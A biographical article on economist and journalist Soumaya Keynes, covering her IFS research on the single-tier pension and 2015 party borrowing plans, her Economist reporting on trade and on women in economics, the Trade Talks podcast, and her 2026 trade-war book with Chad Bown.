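# Soumaya Keynes: economics journalist, Financial Times columnist and podcast host

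## Education and early work as an economist

Soumaya Keynes (born 1989) is a British economist and journalist who writes an economics column for the Financial Times (FT) and hosts its weekly podcast, The Economics Show. She took two economics degrees at Cambridge, finishing in 2011, and then worked briefly at the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry. From 2012 to May 2015 she was a researcher at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute that analyses British tax, spending and pensions. She joined The Economist in June 2015 and stayed for eight years. In 2017 she and the trade economist Chad Bown started Trade Talks, a podcast on the economics of trade policy. She moved to the FT in July 2023, according to her Porchlight Books author page, and began hosting The Economics Show in May 2024.

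Microeconomics is the study of how people, households and firms make choices and respond to changes in prices or rules. Macroeconomics is the study of the economy as a whole, including growth, inflation, unemployment and government borrowing. Productivity is output per unit of input, most often per hour worked, and economists measure it for single firms as well as for countries. Much of Keynes's later work is about trade, and it refers constantly to tariffs, which are taxes on imported goods, and to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the international body that administers trade rules and hears disputes between governments.

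### Cambridge and the Treasury

Keynes studied at Trinity College, Cambridge, where she took a first-class BA in economics in 2010 and an MPhil, a one-year master's degree, with distinction in 2011. She is a great-great-niece of John Maynard Keynes, whose work in the 1930s did more than anyone's to make macroeconomics a separate field. She has said that she at first avoided macroeconomics and concentrated on microeconomics partly because of the family connection.

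Keynes's advice to newcomers to economics is fairly unmathematical. In Discover Economics' *The Power Of Thinking Like An Economist With Soumaya Keynes*, a podcast episode for students and teachers, she talked about how the neatness of maths might hold a student back in economics. She encouraged listeners to approach the subject through something they already cared about, such as climate change, social justice or opera. She also discussed the difference between correlation, where two things move together, and causation, where one brings about the other. Asked in The Browser's *Browser Interviews* what a newcomer should read, she recommended economic history as the best introduction.

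Keynes was a policy adviser on banking and credit at the Treasury, according to the World Economic Forum's *Soumaya Keynes*. She held the job between finishing her master's degree and joining the IFS in 2012, so it cannot have lasted much more than a year. The Treasury does not normally publish its officials' advice, and her public record as an economist starts at the IFS.

According to the National Press Foundation, Keynes spent three years at the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), working on state pensions and the public finances. She was one of eighteen contributors to *The IFS Green Budget* (Adam, Browne and colleagues, 2013), the institute's annual study of the choices facing the chancellor before the Budget. *Soumaya Keynes*, her entry in the RePEc index of economics research, lists a 2014 working paper on how the state pension redistributes money between people. It also lists a 2016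 article, published after she had left for journalism, comparing health, disability and mortality among older people in England and the United States.

### The single-tier pension study

In January 2013 the Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition government published a plan to reform the state pension. That July, Rowena Crawford, Keynes and Gemma Tetlow published *A single-tier pension: what does it really mean?*, an IFS report on who would gain or lose from the plan.

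The existing pension had two parts. Workers earned the basic state pension by paying National Insurance, a contribution on earnings. The full amount required 30 years of contributions or credits, according to the House of Commons Library's *Single tier State Pension* (2014). It was worth £107 a week at the time of the announcement. The other part, the state second pension, depended partly on earnings, and self-employed people earned only the basic pension. Employees could also "contract out", which meant that they and their employers paid lower National Insurance and the employees gave up the second pension for those years, usually because a workplace or private scheme was meant to replace it.

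The government proposed to replace both parts with one flat-rate pension for people reaching pension age from April 2016. A full pension would take 35 years of contributions or credits, and people with fewer years would get a proportionate share. The government's illustrative rate was £144 a week in 2012–13 prices, which the Pensions Policy Institute (2014) described as just above the minimum income that means-tested benefits already guaranteed to pensioners. Tetlow, Crawford and Keynes put the expected rate at around £146, probably because they used a later year's prices.

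The changeover was the difficult part, because someone aged 60 in 2016 might have forty years of contributions under the old rules. The government decided to value each person's record twice in April 2016, once under the old rules and once as if the new rules had always applied, with deductions for years of contracting out. People would start with the higher amount. Each further year of contributions would then add one thirty-fifth of the full rate, about £4 a week, until they reached the flat rate. Anyone already above the flat rate would keep the excess but build up nothing more.

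Suppose a woman has 35 qualifying years, never contracted out, and spent many of those years raising children before 2002, when carers began to get credits towards the second pension. The old rules might give her £115 a week. The new rules give her the full £146, so she gains £31. Now suppose a teacher contracted out for most of his career, and his two valuations come to £115 and £100. He starts with £115, the same as before. If he works three more years, he reaches about £127, still well short of the rate the government announced.

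To find out how common such cases were, the authors needed real people's full working histories. The IFS describes a data set that linked lifetime National Insurance records to the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, a survey that follows people aged 50 and over. The contribution records supplied the pension history, and the survey added facts the tax system does not hold, such as household wealth. The authors could then work out entitlements under the old and new rules and compare the gains of different groups. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a charity concerned with poverty, paid for most of the work.

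Employee Benefits, a trade magazine, reported the main results: 17% of those closest to retirement would get exactly the single-tier amount, 23% would get more and 61% less (the shares add to 101 because of rounding). Contracting out was the main reason so many fell short. The shortfall is less alarming than it sounds, because these people had paid lower contributions for years and most of them had been building up another pension with the difference. Getting less than £146 also didn't mean that a person had lost by the reform, as the teacher's case shows.

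The average gains were small. Women near retirement gained £5.23 a week, under 4% of the flat rate, and men gained £1.62. The fifth of people with the least wealth gained £3.97, against £2.18 for the wealthiest fifth. But these averages include both people whose pension hardly changed and people who gained a good deal. The largest gains went to those who had spent long periods out of work, in low-paid work or in self-employment.

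For younger people the result reversed. Among those born after the mid-1980s the reform cut the state pension of almost everyone. Someone born in 1986 who spent 35 years as a low earner would receive nearly £1,000 a year less than under the existing system, and a high earner of the same age could lose nearly £2,300. In The Independent's *Younger people left worse off under new state pension plan*, Keynes put the low earner's loss at £21 a week. (That comes to about £1,090 a year, so the two press accounts do not quite match.)

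The loss comes from ending the second pension. A low earner who gets £146 under the new rules would have had about £167 under the old ones, made up of £107 in basic pension and roughly £60 in second pension built up over 35 years. The new system replaces that £60 with only about £39 above the old basic rate. High earners lose more because the old system would have paid them a larger second pension. The double valuation protected a 60-year-old from most of this loss by preserving what they had already built up under the old rules, but a 27-year-old had built up very little.

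The same reasoning explains why two seemingly contradictory findings about carers both hold. Carers were among the main winners in the July report, but six months earlier the IFS had concluded that women who took time out to care for children would end up with a lower pension in the long run, as quoted in The Independent's *'Vast majority' will be worse off following state pension shake-up*. Older women gained because the new rules gave full value to caring years that the second pension had ignored. Younger women would have earned second-pension credits for those years anyway, and the reform took those credits away. The self-employed were the clearest exception, since they had no second pension to lose.

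Steve Webb, the pensions minister, replied that the vast majority of people approaching retirement would see a higher state pension over the whole of their retirement, which is a different measure from weekly income on the day a person retires. The government had promised to raise the flat rate each year by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5% (the "triple lock"), whereas the old second pension rose only with prices. A new pension that starts lower can therefore eventually overtake an old one. The wait might be short for an older person, but the IFS calculated that some people in their twenties would have to live to 105.

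The results for people near retirement are based on actual careers, while those for someone born in 1986 are based on an imagined career and assume that governments would otherwise have left the old system alone for another forty years. Tetlow's own history of the pension gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Parliament legislated for earnings-related pensions in 1975, and governments then spent more than thirty years cutting them back because of the cost. The basic pension in 1974 was worth about £145 a week, adjusted for earnings growth since, so the reform returned the system almost to where it had started, though with far wider coverage. Tom McPhail of the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown thought the IFS had been too kind to the reform, because he did not believe the triple lock was affordable.

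Keynes said the reform would make the state pension easier to predict for people in their twenties and thirties, but also smaller, so "they will need to save more privately for their retirement". Webb replied that younger employees would also have a right to a workplace pension.

Parliament passed the reform in 2014, and the new pension began in April 2016 at £155.65 a week. Keynes had left the IFS by then, but the institute was still making the point about the 17%. It called the new system's simplicity "at best misunderstood and at worst overstated" in Public Finance's *Single tier pension reform "will leave many worse off"* (2016). The shortfall was always going to shrink as people with long contracted-out careers retired. In a December 2023 report, the IFS cited a government estimate that 80% of people reaching pension age by the mid-2030s will get the full amount.

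### The parties' borrowing plans in 2015

Some of Keynes's work at the IFS involved macroeconomics. Before the general election of May 2015, she worked with Crawford, Carl Emmerson and Tetlow on *Post-election austerity: parties' plans compared*, which examined how much each party would borrow and what spending cuts or tax rises it would need to get there. The IFS's *Deficit cut by half but next government will still have a big job to do* gives the paper's date as 23 April, two weeks before the vote.

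The deficit, the gap between what the government spends and what it raises, was 5.0% of national income in 2014–15. It had peaked at 10.2% in 2009–10, according to the authors' summary, which the campaign group 38 Degrees republished in *Public spending* (2015). All four parties in the study promised to reduce the deficit further, but none gave full plans for each year.

The authors therefore took a party's borrowing target, added the cost or yield of the tax and benefit policies in its manifesto, and treated what was left as cuts the party would have to find. Much of this total fell on "unprotected" departments, those outside the areas a party had promised to shield, such as health, schools and overseas aid. The IFS's press release, *Public finance plans of Conservatives, Labour, Liberal Democrats and SNP leave much unanswered*, gives the main results.

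| Party | Cut in borrowing, % of national income | Revenue expected from curbing tax avoidance | Implied real cuts to unprotected departments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conservatives | 5.2 | £5 billion | £30 billion |
| Labour | 3.6 or more | £7.5 billion | £1 billion |
| Liberal Democrats | 3.9 | £10 billion | £12 billion |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 3.6 | no comparable sum | 4.3% outside health and aid |

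The Conservatives had a clear target of eliminating the deficit by 2018–19, but Keynes, speaking for the report, said they had "provided next to no detail on how they would do it". She said detail was missing on the measures against tax avoidance, £10 billion of benefit cuts and the £30 billion of cuts to departments. The tax policies the party had set out added up to a giveaway, and the benefit cuts it had specified came to a tenth of what it had promised.

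Labour promised a surplus on the current budget, which compares revenue with day-to-day spending and excludes investment, but did not say when it would achieve the surplus or how large it would be. The authors had to assume both. They took the coalition's investment plans as given and calculated that meeting the pledge would require reducing borrowing by at least 3.6% of national income. For spending, they assumed that Labour would keep to the coalition's plans for 2015–16 and then roughly freeze spending by unprotected departments.

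The authors acknowledged that the £30 billion figure came from a target the Conservatives had stated, while the £1 billion figure was the least that Labour's words required. Crawford pointed out that Labour's measures would still leave the government borrowing £26 billion a year, and that the party would need to give more detail if it wanted to borrow less. The difference would also affect national debt, which stood at about 80% of national income. The authors expected it to fall to 72% under the Conservatives but perhaps only to 77% under Labour, a gap of about £90 billion.

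The Liberal Democrats were more open about their totals, but relied on £10 billion from measures against tax avoidance, which the authors considered highly uncertain. The SNP campaigned against austerity, but its figures implied the same total reduction in borrowing as Labour's, spread over more years. They also implied lower total spending than Labour's by 2019–20.

The avoidance figures are the weakest part of the arithmetic. The press release calls the other three parties' assumptions "largely made up", but the calculations still include the money. If that money had not come in, each of those parties would have needed further cuts, higher taxes or more borrowing, and Labour's £1 billion would have risen to as much as £8.5 billion.

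The Conservatives won the election on 7 May. Keynes's last IFS publication, a bulletin on the public finances, came out on 22 May, and she started at The Economist the following month.

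## Reporting and editing at The Economist, 2015 to 2023

Keynes's first article for The Economist, on public debt, appeared on 3 June 2015, less than two weeks after her last IFS bulletin. For the next three years she wrote about economics in general from London. She then covered trade from Washington for about three years, before returning to London to write about Europe and then Britain.

### Posts and dates

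| Post | Base | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economics correspondent | London | June 2015 to mid-2018 |
| US economics and trade editor | Washington | From June 2018 |
| Trade and globalisation editor | Washington | From 2019 |
| European economics editor | London | From 17 May, almost certainly 2021 |
| Britain economics editor | London | By January 2023, until she left that year |

Some biographies list her as Britain economics editor for all eight years, but that can't be right, because she spent about three of them in the United States. The most reliable dates are June 2015, when she joined, and June 2018, the date The Economist's media directory gave for her promotion. Economic Rockstar (2018), a podcast that interviewed her that July, still called her economics and trade correspondent.

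Her job titles in Washington overlap. The American-German Institute called her trade and globalisation editor when it interviewed her about Joe Biden's trade policy, probably in late 2020 or early 2021. Talking Biz News, which reports on business journalists, called her US economics editor when it announced that she was leaving to cover Europe. It said she had been in the United States for three years and would start the new job on 17 May. Counting three years from June 2018 suggests 2021, when 17 May was a Monday. The Browser later introduced her as writing about European economics from London, so she did take up the post.

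She became Britain economics editor at some point in the twenty months before January 2023, when *Why Are There So Few Women In Economics?* (Islam, 2023) gave that as her title.

### Unsigned articles and Free Exchange

The Economist prints most articles without the writer's name and presents them as the view of the whole paper. A 2018 editorial against tariffs is therefore poor evidence of what Keynes thought, even though she covered tariffs. Her own views are clearest in interviews, talks and podcasts. The best evidence that she wrote a particular article is a statement by Keynes, the paper or an awarding body.

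Much of her early writing was for Free Exchange, the name of both a column and a blog at The Economist. A typical Free Exchange article takes an economic question and reviews recent research on it for people who don't read economics journals. The writer has to explain what each paper measured and how far to believe it. Keynes had produced research of this kind at the IFS, so the work was partly familiar to her.

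In London she covered subjects as varied as quinoa and lotteries, according to the National Press Foundation. She also worked on the Big Mac index, The Economist's rough test of whether a currency is too expensive. If a Big Mac costs $5 in America and £4 in Britain, the price is the same in both countries when a pound buys $1.25. If the pound trades at $1.50 instead, it is 20% overvalued by the index's measure.

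### Tariffs, the WTO and the 2020 award

Keynes took up the Washington job a month before the first American tariffs on Chinese goods began in July 2018. China retaliated, and the two countries were soon in a trade war. The Center for Automotive Research, an American research institute, says she also covered the renegotiation of NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, and "the plight of the World Trade Organization".

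The WTO's main problem was with its courts. A country that lost a trade dispute could appeal to a standing body of judges, three of whom had to hear each case. The United States refused to approve new judges as the old ones' terms ended, and in December 2019 too few remained to hear new appeals. A government that lost a dispute could then avoid the ruling by appealing, because no one could hear the appeal.

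Keynes spoke in favour of settling trade disputes through bodies such as the WTO at a car industry conference in the summer of 2018. In September 2019 she told David Beckworth, an economist who hosts a podcast for the Mercatus Center, that Donald Trump's tweets about trade had created uncertainty that went beyond the tariffs themselves.

In August 2019 The Economist published *The trade war is leading some firms to crimp investment*, an article on one effect of that uncertainty. It is unsigned, but Keynes discussed the same subject in a video interview dated the same day. A firm that knows it will pay a 10% tariff on imported parts can work out whether a new factory is still worth building. If the tariff might be zero or 25% by the time the factory opens, the firm may do better to wait, because it can't easily get its money back from a half-built factory. So a threatened tariff can reduce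 investment even if the government never imposes it.

Her best-documented article from these years is *The cost of managed trade*, a column from 2020. *2020 Best in Business Awards Honorees*, from the Society for Advancing Business Editing and Writing (SABEW), an American association of business journalists, lists her as its author and as the winner for commentary among medium-sized news organisations. According to SABEW's *2020 Best in Business Honorees*, the judges praised the column's "refreshingly blunt cadence" and its grasp of economic history. One of them liked that it explained a complex topic clearly, "taking a position and backing it up with data". SABEW reports that the competition drew 1,126 entries from 161 news organisations and that the ceremony took place on 11 May, presumably in 2021, which would be six days before Keynes stopped being a trade editor.

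Managed trade means governments agree how much one country will buy from another, instead of lowering barriers and leaving the quantities to firms. The obvious example in 2020 was the "phase one" deal between the United States and China. Porchlight Books says the award was for commentary on the first Trump administration's trade policy, so the deal was very likely part of the column's subject. Funke and Wende record in *The US–China phase one trade deal* that the two governments signed it on 15 January 2020, and it took effect a month later. China promised to raise its imports from the United States by about $200 billion over two years, compared with their 2017 level.

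The journal American Affairs considered it a clear American victory that the deal left nearly all the tariffs in place, and noted that China had also made commitments on intellectual property, its currency and forced technology transfer. Critics thought China's promised purchases distracted from the reasons for the trade war. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s China trade deal doesn’t even get us back to square one* (2020) pointed out that the purchase commitments would expire after two years, while China's subsidies to state-owned firms and its limits on government purchases from foreigners remained. Chad Bown, by then Keynes's podcast partner for more than two years, called the omission of subsidies "a giant hole".

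The purchases turned out badly too. The deal had promised $200 billion of extra sales. Bown later estimated that the trade war and the deal together cost American exporters $26 billion of sales to China in 2020 and another $39 billion in 2021, according to Reason's *Trump's Trade Deal With China Was an Abject Failure*. The pandemic disrupted trade in both years, which makes any such estimate uncertain. Some of the damage predated the deal. BMW moved much of its production of one model from South Carolina to China after tariffs cut its American profits by about $338 million in 2018.

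### Women in economics

Keynes wrote *Inefficient equilibrium*, an article about the shortage of women in academic economics, for The Economist's 2017 Christmas issue. It is her best-known work from her years in London, and she has since discussed the subject in talks and broadcasts, including a three-part series for the BBC.

According to the article, women made up 20% of senior economists in Europe and 15% in the United States. These figures probably came from The Economist's own count. Bruegel, a Brussels research institute, counted the women among full professors at twenty leading European economics departments in spring 2017, and noted that The Economist did a similar analysis of Europe and the United States a few months later.

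The share of economists who are women varies widely within Europe. Using the RePEc index of more than 52,000 authors, the Banque de France found that women made up 30% of economists in Italy and 26% in France, but only 18% in Britain. The share was 16% in America and just 6% in Japan, China and India. These figures are not directly comparable with Keynes's because RePEc includes junior researchers as well as professors, but they also suggest that women are more underrepresented in the English-speaking countries than in much of Europe.

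Keynes traced the imbalance back to undergraduate courses, which had 2.9 men for every woman. A woman who got a B in her first economics class was much more likely to drop the subject than a man with the same grade. The gap then widened, with only 29% of women winning promotion to tenure, a permanent university post, against 56% of men.

A gap in promotion does not prove unfair treatment, since the men might have published more. Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn, with the psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams, checked for this in a 2014 paper that the New Statesman summarised. They found that men and women with the same number of published articles had the same chance of promotion in most academic fields, but economics was the exception. A count of articles does not measure their quality, however, and differences in quality could in principle explain some of the remaining gap.

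Keynes gave several reasons why a woman's record might look weaker than it was. Women more often worked in fields unfamiliar to the mostly male editors of the leading journals, which could make their papers harder to publish there. Students' teaching evaluations, which universities consider in promotions, discriminated against women. The most researched reason concerned papers that women co-wrote.

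### Credit for co-authored papers

Heather Sarsons, then a doctoral student at Harvard, studied economists who came up for tenure at 30 leading American universities between 1985 and 2014. She found that women published as much as men but were twice as likely to be refused, as Inside Higher Ed reported. (Keynes's tenure figures imply refusal rates of 71% and 44%, a smaller ratio, so they probably describe a different group of economists.)

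Sarsons then separated solo papers from co-authored ones. Men and women who wrote mostly alone had similar tenure rates once she allowed for the quality of their papers, according to *Men get credit where women do not*, a post on UO Matters, a University of Oregon blog. Each co-authored paper, however, raised a man's chance of tenure by about 8% and a woman's by only about 2%. The Harvard Gazette's *Women in men's shadows* (2016) called this a "co-author penalty".

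Economists usually list a paper's authors alphabetically, so a tenure committee can't tell from the order of names who did most of the work. It has to guess, and it may guess that the man did more. In sociology, where the order of names often reflects who did what, Sarsons found no such penalty. This fits her explanation well, although sociology also differs from economics in other ways, including having far more women.

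Her first study used only publication and tenure records, so it couldn't rule out that a committee knew things those records don't show. The women in her sample might have contributed less to their joint papers, or more often worked with senior colleagues who supplied the main idea.

Three years after Keynes's article, Sarsons published the final version of her paper with three co-authors, having made a point of writing the first version alone. *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2020) addressed the problem with two experiments. The researchers controlled what evaluators knew about a group's work, so hidden differences between the men's and women's contributions couldn't explain the results. They still found bias in how people shared out the credit. The tenure findings also held up. Men had similar chances of tenure whether they wrote alone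 or with others, while women's chances fell the more they co-authored. The researchers concluded that gender and stereotypes best explained the results taken together.

This research strengthens the part of Keynes's article about tenure. It can't explain why so few women choose economics at eighteen, because they make that choice years before any committee looks at their papers.

### Why the imbalance matters

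Keynes argued that the shortage of women harmed economics as well as the women themselves. Male and female economists differ on average in their views, with women more open to policies that redistribute income, for example. The views of a mostly male profession therefore differ from those economists would hold if more of them were women.

That argument needs an extra step, because a difference of opinion harms research only if opinions affect the research. Opinions plausibly affect which questions people study, and Keynes's point about women choosing less familiar fields supports this. It is harder to show that opinions change the answers. The tenure evidence suggests a simpler harm that doesn't depend on men and women thinking differently. If committees undervalue women's joint work, universities will sometimes turn down the better economist.

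The article's title refers to an inefficient equilibrium, a situation that leaves people worse off than they could be but that nobody has a reason to change by acting alone. Keynes argued that young women won't feel they belong in economics until there are more women on the faculty, but there won't be more women on the faculty until more young women choose economics. Waiting will not fix this kind of problem. Keynes thought the gap had to shrink but did not expect that to be easy, partly because people see economics as a male subject.

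### The 2018 TEDx talk

Keynes presented the same material as a kind of detective story at TEDxCambridgeUniversity in 2018. She opened with George Stigler, a Nobel prizewinner at the University of Chicago, who once told a class that he would quit the day his department hired a woman, as Islam recounts. She then moved to the present, when women held 9% of tenured professorships in the top ten American departments.

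She offered three possible explanations: women might like economics less than men do, they might produce less or weaker research, or the profession might discriminate against them. Sarsons's results pointed towards discrimination, but Keynes accepted that men and women could still differ in productivity in ways that were hard to measure. She turned to Erin Hengel, an economist then at the University of Liverpool, to address that possibility. Hengel had found that women's papers were easier to read than men's but took six months longer to get through the journals.

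Hengel's finding matters because universities judge productivity largely by counting publications. If a man and a woman who are equally good economists each spend a year writing a paper, and editors and referees ask only the woman for six more months of revisions, she will have published less when she comes up for tenure and will look less productive to the committee. Discrimination would then be partly responsible for the publication counts that seem to rule it out. But women may instead simply care more about clear writing, or some of the delay may come from authors who are slow to revise.

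Keynes concluded that prejudice was probably at least part of the answer, and was more troubled that the measures people use to judge fairness might be unfair. In a later interview with Discover Economics, she returned to the question of choice, which the tenure research leaves open. She talked about why men disproportionately pick economics and women pick subjects such as psychology, and about the messages students absorb without noticing.

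### Money Talks and Britain's economy

Keynes was a guest on Money Talks, The Economist's podcast on economics and business, in August 2019, when she discussed Trump's decision to delay some of his new tariffs on Chinese goods. She later co-hosted the show, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies and InPublishing's *FT launches new weekly podcast*. Champions Speakers, an agency that offers her for events, says the show's subjects in her time included pay transparency, Europe's energy crisis and the disruption of global supply chains. It also says that Money Talks twice won best business podcast at the British Podcast Awards and that Keynes received a Press Gazette nomination for her work on productivity. Agencies write such profiles to win bookings, so these honours are less certain than the SABEW award, which appears in the society's own list.

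In her last post, she returned to the British economy, which she had studied at the IFS. Its largest long-run problem was weak productivity. On 9 June 2022 The Economist published *Britain's productivity problem is long-standing and getting worse*, which drew on research by John Fernald of the business school INSEAD and Robert Inklaar of the University of Groningen. They argued that most of Britain's slowdown in the decade before the pandemic reflected a slowdown in America, which sets the pace for productivity elsewhere (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, 2022).

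Suppose American productivity growth falls from 2% a year to 1%, and Britain's falls from 2% to 0.8%. Britain has slowed by 1.2 percentage points, but it shares one point of that with America. Only the remaining 0.2 needs a specifically British explanation, such as poor infrastructure or low investment. The finding is only partly reassuring, because a country that shares in a global slowdown may have been far behind America before it began.

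The article is unsigned, and Keynes may have been covering either Europe or Britain when it appeared. Her beat and the reported nomination make her a plausible author, but a colleague could equally well have written it.

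## Trade Talks and the book with Chad Bown

Keynes made the Trade Talks podcast with Chad Bown for more than four of her years at The Economist. They later wrote a book, *How to Win a Trade War* (2026). Between the podcast and the book, both changed their minds about how far international rules could restrain China.

### How the podcast began

Keynes wanted to launch an economics podcast and auditioned several co-hosts, including Bown. She and Bown were pleased with their very technical pilot, but a colleague told her it had destroyed the will to live. Keynes told Fortune's Lichtenberg (2026), in *The definitive guide to trade wars just dropped*, that she decided she had found her partner. They made the show on nights and weekends, without advertising, and kept their day jobs.

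Bown had spent his whole career on trade. He finished his doctorate in 1999, taught at Brandeis University, advised the Obama White House in 2010–11 and worked at the World Bank, according to his *Curriculum Vita* (2026). In 2016 he joined the Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE), a Washington think tank. Much of his research covered WTO disputes and antidumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices.

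*Trade Talks* began with a seven-minute introduction on 11 August 2017. PIIE billed the show as "weekly and geeky" on its *Trade Talks* page. The hosts made a special episode the following week, when Donald Trump ordered an investigation into China's treatment of American intellectual property. The official launch followed on 1 September with an episode on NAFTA. That autumn's episodes ranged from solar panels and a no-deal Brexit to sanctions on North Korea, according to Play Podcasts' episode list. The fourth episode was about the Trump administration's hostility to the WTO, more than two years before the WTO's appeals court stopped working.

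### Turning law and research into conversation

American presidents can impose many tariffs without a new vote in Congress, but only under an existing law. Section 232, for example, covers imports that threaten national security, and Section 301 covers unfair foreign practices. Keynes had expected trade reporting to be about which economic model worked best. Instead she "essentially became a lawyer", she told the Nobel prizewinner Paul Krugman when he took her place as host of The Economics Show to interview her for an episode titled *How to Win a Trade War*.

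A typical episode discussed one law, dispute or piece of research with a guest who had worked on it. In Asia Society's *So You Want to Be a Trade Negotiator*, Wendy Cutler, a former American negotiator, explained how governments bargain over trade deals. The economist Nina Pavcnik discussed the effects of trade in India, Vietnam and Brazil. Reason's short review, *Trade Talks*, praised the guests who traded for a living, such as entrepreneurs and logistics managers, and credited the hosts with covering the rise in shipping costs in March 2021, before it became one of the year's big economic stories.

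Bown and Keynes also used the interviews in their research paper *Why Trump shot the Sheriffs* (2020), quoting four podcast guests to help explain why the United States had disabled the WTO's appeals court. Their explanation was largely about antidumping duties and similar defences against imports. Such measures were the subject of nearly two-thirds of the 141 disputes that other members brought against the United States between 1995 and January 2017, but of barely a third of disputes between other countries.

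Many of those cases were about "zeroing", a way of calculating how far a foreign firm has underpriced its goods. Suppose a firm charges $100 for a product at home and makes two sales in America, one at $90 and one at $110. Its average American price is $100, so on average it is not dumping. An official who uses zeroing counts the first sale as $10 of dumping and the second as nothing, instead of letting it cancel out the first. The official then finds $10 of dumping on $200 of sales and can charge a 5% duty. Negotiators had chosen not to specify in the WTO agreement whether this was allowed. The United States then faced nearly 20 disputes over it, and usually lost such cases.

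The share of American imports under such duties fell from 5.5% in 1999 to 1.9% in 2013. Bown and Keynes treated the fall as circumstantial evidence that the WTO had limited America's defences. They took the American complaint seriously, although they had criticised the Trump administration's response on the podcast.

### The Vaughn interview

The best example of the hosts' method is episode 111 of Trade Talks, *Trade Policy Under Trump*, recorded on 22 November 2019. Their guest, Stephen Vaughn, had been chief lawyer to Robert Lighthizer, Trump's trade representative, until that April, and had earlier represented steel companies. Bown told the audience that the aim was to explain the administration's thinking, not to win the argument. Keynes began by asking Vaughn, who listened to the podcast, what she and Bown had got wrong.

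Vaughn said that Washington's trade experts conflated three questions: what trade policy should be, how to help the people it hurts, and who should decide it. He thought they answered all three by deferring to the WTO, but he wanted elected American officials to have more freedom. When Keynes asked whether the Chinese state should have the same freedom, Vaughn said yes, and that other governments were already using theirs.

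She then asked why Washington hadn't assembled a coalition of countries and perhaps brought a big case against China at the WTO. Vaughn pointed to joint statements with the EU and Japan, but Keynes said that everything she had heard suggested those talks were an afterthought. He added that the American case against Airbus subsidies had taken 15 years, while China wanted to reach its industrial targets by 2025. He had also seen little sign of a willing coalition under three administrations. The EU in particular was careful not to choose between the United States and China.

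Keynes accepted that Americans were impatient, but she doubted that China would take notice without a united front, and said that building one "just does take time". Vaughn asked what the United States should do in the meantime. He said it could not control what other governments did, but it could control access to its own market.

Both positions relied on uncertain assumptions. Keynes's strategy depended on allies being willing to join, and Vaughn's depended on China valuing the American market more than its industrial policy. Earlier in the interview, Keynes had raised the second problem by asking whether threats to cut Chinese technology firms off from American suppliers might encourage China to subsidise its own.

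### Farewell, pause and return

The FT dated Keynes's time as co-host to 2017–21, and according to Bown's CV, it ended in October 2021. But she said goodbye to listeners in episode 160, about the war in Ukraine and wheat, according to Metacast's *How Putin’s war could disrupt global food supplies*. The food policy institute IFPRI, where the guest worked, posted its summary of that episode under the same title on 16 March 2022. The previous episode on Metacast's list covers a steel deal that the EU and the United States reached at the end of October 2021. The most likely explanation is that Keynes stopped co-hosting regularly around then and came back for the farewell.

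Bown continued the podcast alone until he became chief economist at the US State Department on 29 January 2024 (Bown, *Curriculum Vita*, 2024). The next day he released an eleven-minute goodbye episode with Keynes as his guest. He left the government in January 2025 and revived the show on 8 February, after Trump announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Keynes returned to co-host an emergency episode with a historian, a lawyer and an expert on the dollar, according to Metacast.

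### The argument of the book

Keynes had a child in 2025, wanted a new project and called Bown. Their book came out in May 2026. It is written for a reader who wants to fight a trade war, and Keynes and Bown present themselves as reluctant guides who explain what has worked before.

During Trump's first term, Keynes used "trade war" to mean a spiral of retaliatory trade barriers. She told The Wire China that she now means governments using trade flows as weapons, which they can do through export restrictions as well as tariffs, and slowly as well as suddenly. Bown also includes domestic subsidies. By this broader definition, China was fighting a trade war for years before Trump took office, while by Keynes's old definition the war began with the tariffs of 2018. The claim that China started it therefore depends largely on the broader definition, which Bown admits makes it hard to tell whether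 a country is in a trade war.

The claim needs evidence of what China intended, because most governments subsidise something. Bown relies on Made in China 2025, a 2015 plan that set market-share targets in important industries, and on a 2020 speech by Xi Jinping about "dual circulation". In Bown's account, Xi described a China that would not rely on foreign suppliers while other countries relied on Chinese ones. Keynes adds that dependence is dangerous only when the supplier is willing to exploit it. Britain depends on many countries for goods, usually without harm.

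Keynes said in EconoFact's *How to Win a Trade War* (2026) that ten years ago she and Bown would have said that nobody wins a trade war and the best strategy is not to fight. Now, she said, "we're forced to fight", and winning may just mean limiting one's own losses. She and Bown count stockpiling and finding new suppliers as ways of fighting, so a government can follow much of their advice without imposing tariffs.

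EconoFact's Michael Klein objected that Trump has loved tariffs for decades and might have imposed them whatever China did. Keynes agreed that Trump had started many trade wars, but expected the chaos around them to pass sooner than the problem of China. Bown noted that three American administrations in a row had reached a similar view of China. But the tariffs may last longer than the chaos. Keynes told Lichtenberg that companies don't want to go back once they have rebuilt their supply chains around new barriers.

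Keynes and Bown disagreed about whether to discuss trade imbalances in the book. China sells the world much more than it buys, and the United States does the reverse. Bown wanted to leave this out because he thinks the remedies are domestic: higher taxes and lower spending in America, and more consumption in China. A tariff on one country mostly moves the deficit to others. Keynes argued that policymakers care about the subject and that China's surplus helps explain how other countries came to depend on it. Economists also argue over whether American borrowing or Chinese saving is to blame, and she thought it worth saying that both are. They included the chapter, which concludes that trade policy is an unreliable way to fix imbalances. Bown said afterwards that Keynes had been right.

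Keynes now views tariffs slightly more favourably than she did. She compares Trump's broad tariffs to party drugs, which give a brief high and a long comedown. A narrow tariff can be more like caffeine if it gives firms a reason to find suppliers outside China. Even then, Chinese goods may reach America through Vietnam, or Vietnam may buy more from China and send America the goods that its own firms can no longer sell at home. Stricter rules about where a product comes from can stop the first but not the second, because those goods are made in Vietnam.

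She also changed her mind about restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that such limits drive Chinese engineers and customers to Chinese competitors. Keynes found this argument powerful, and it resembles the worry she put to Vaughn in 2019. But she has seen no evidence that these side effects outweigh the shortage of computing power the restrictions cause, so on balance she supports them.

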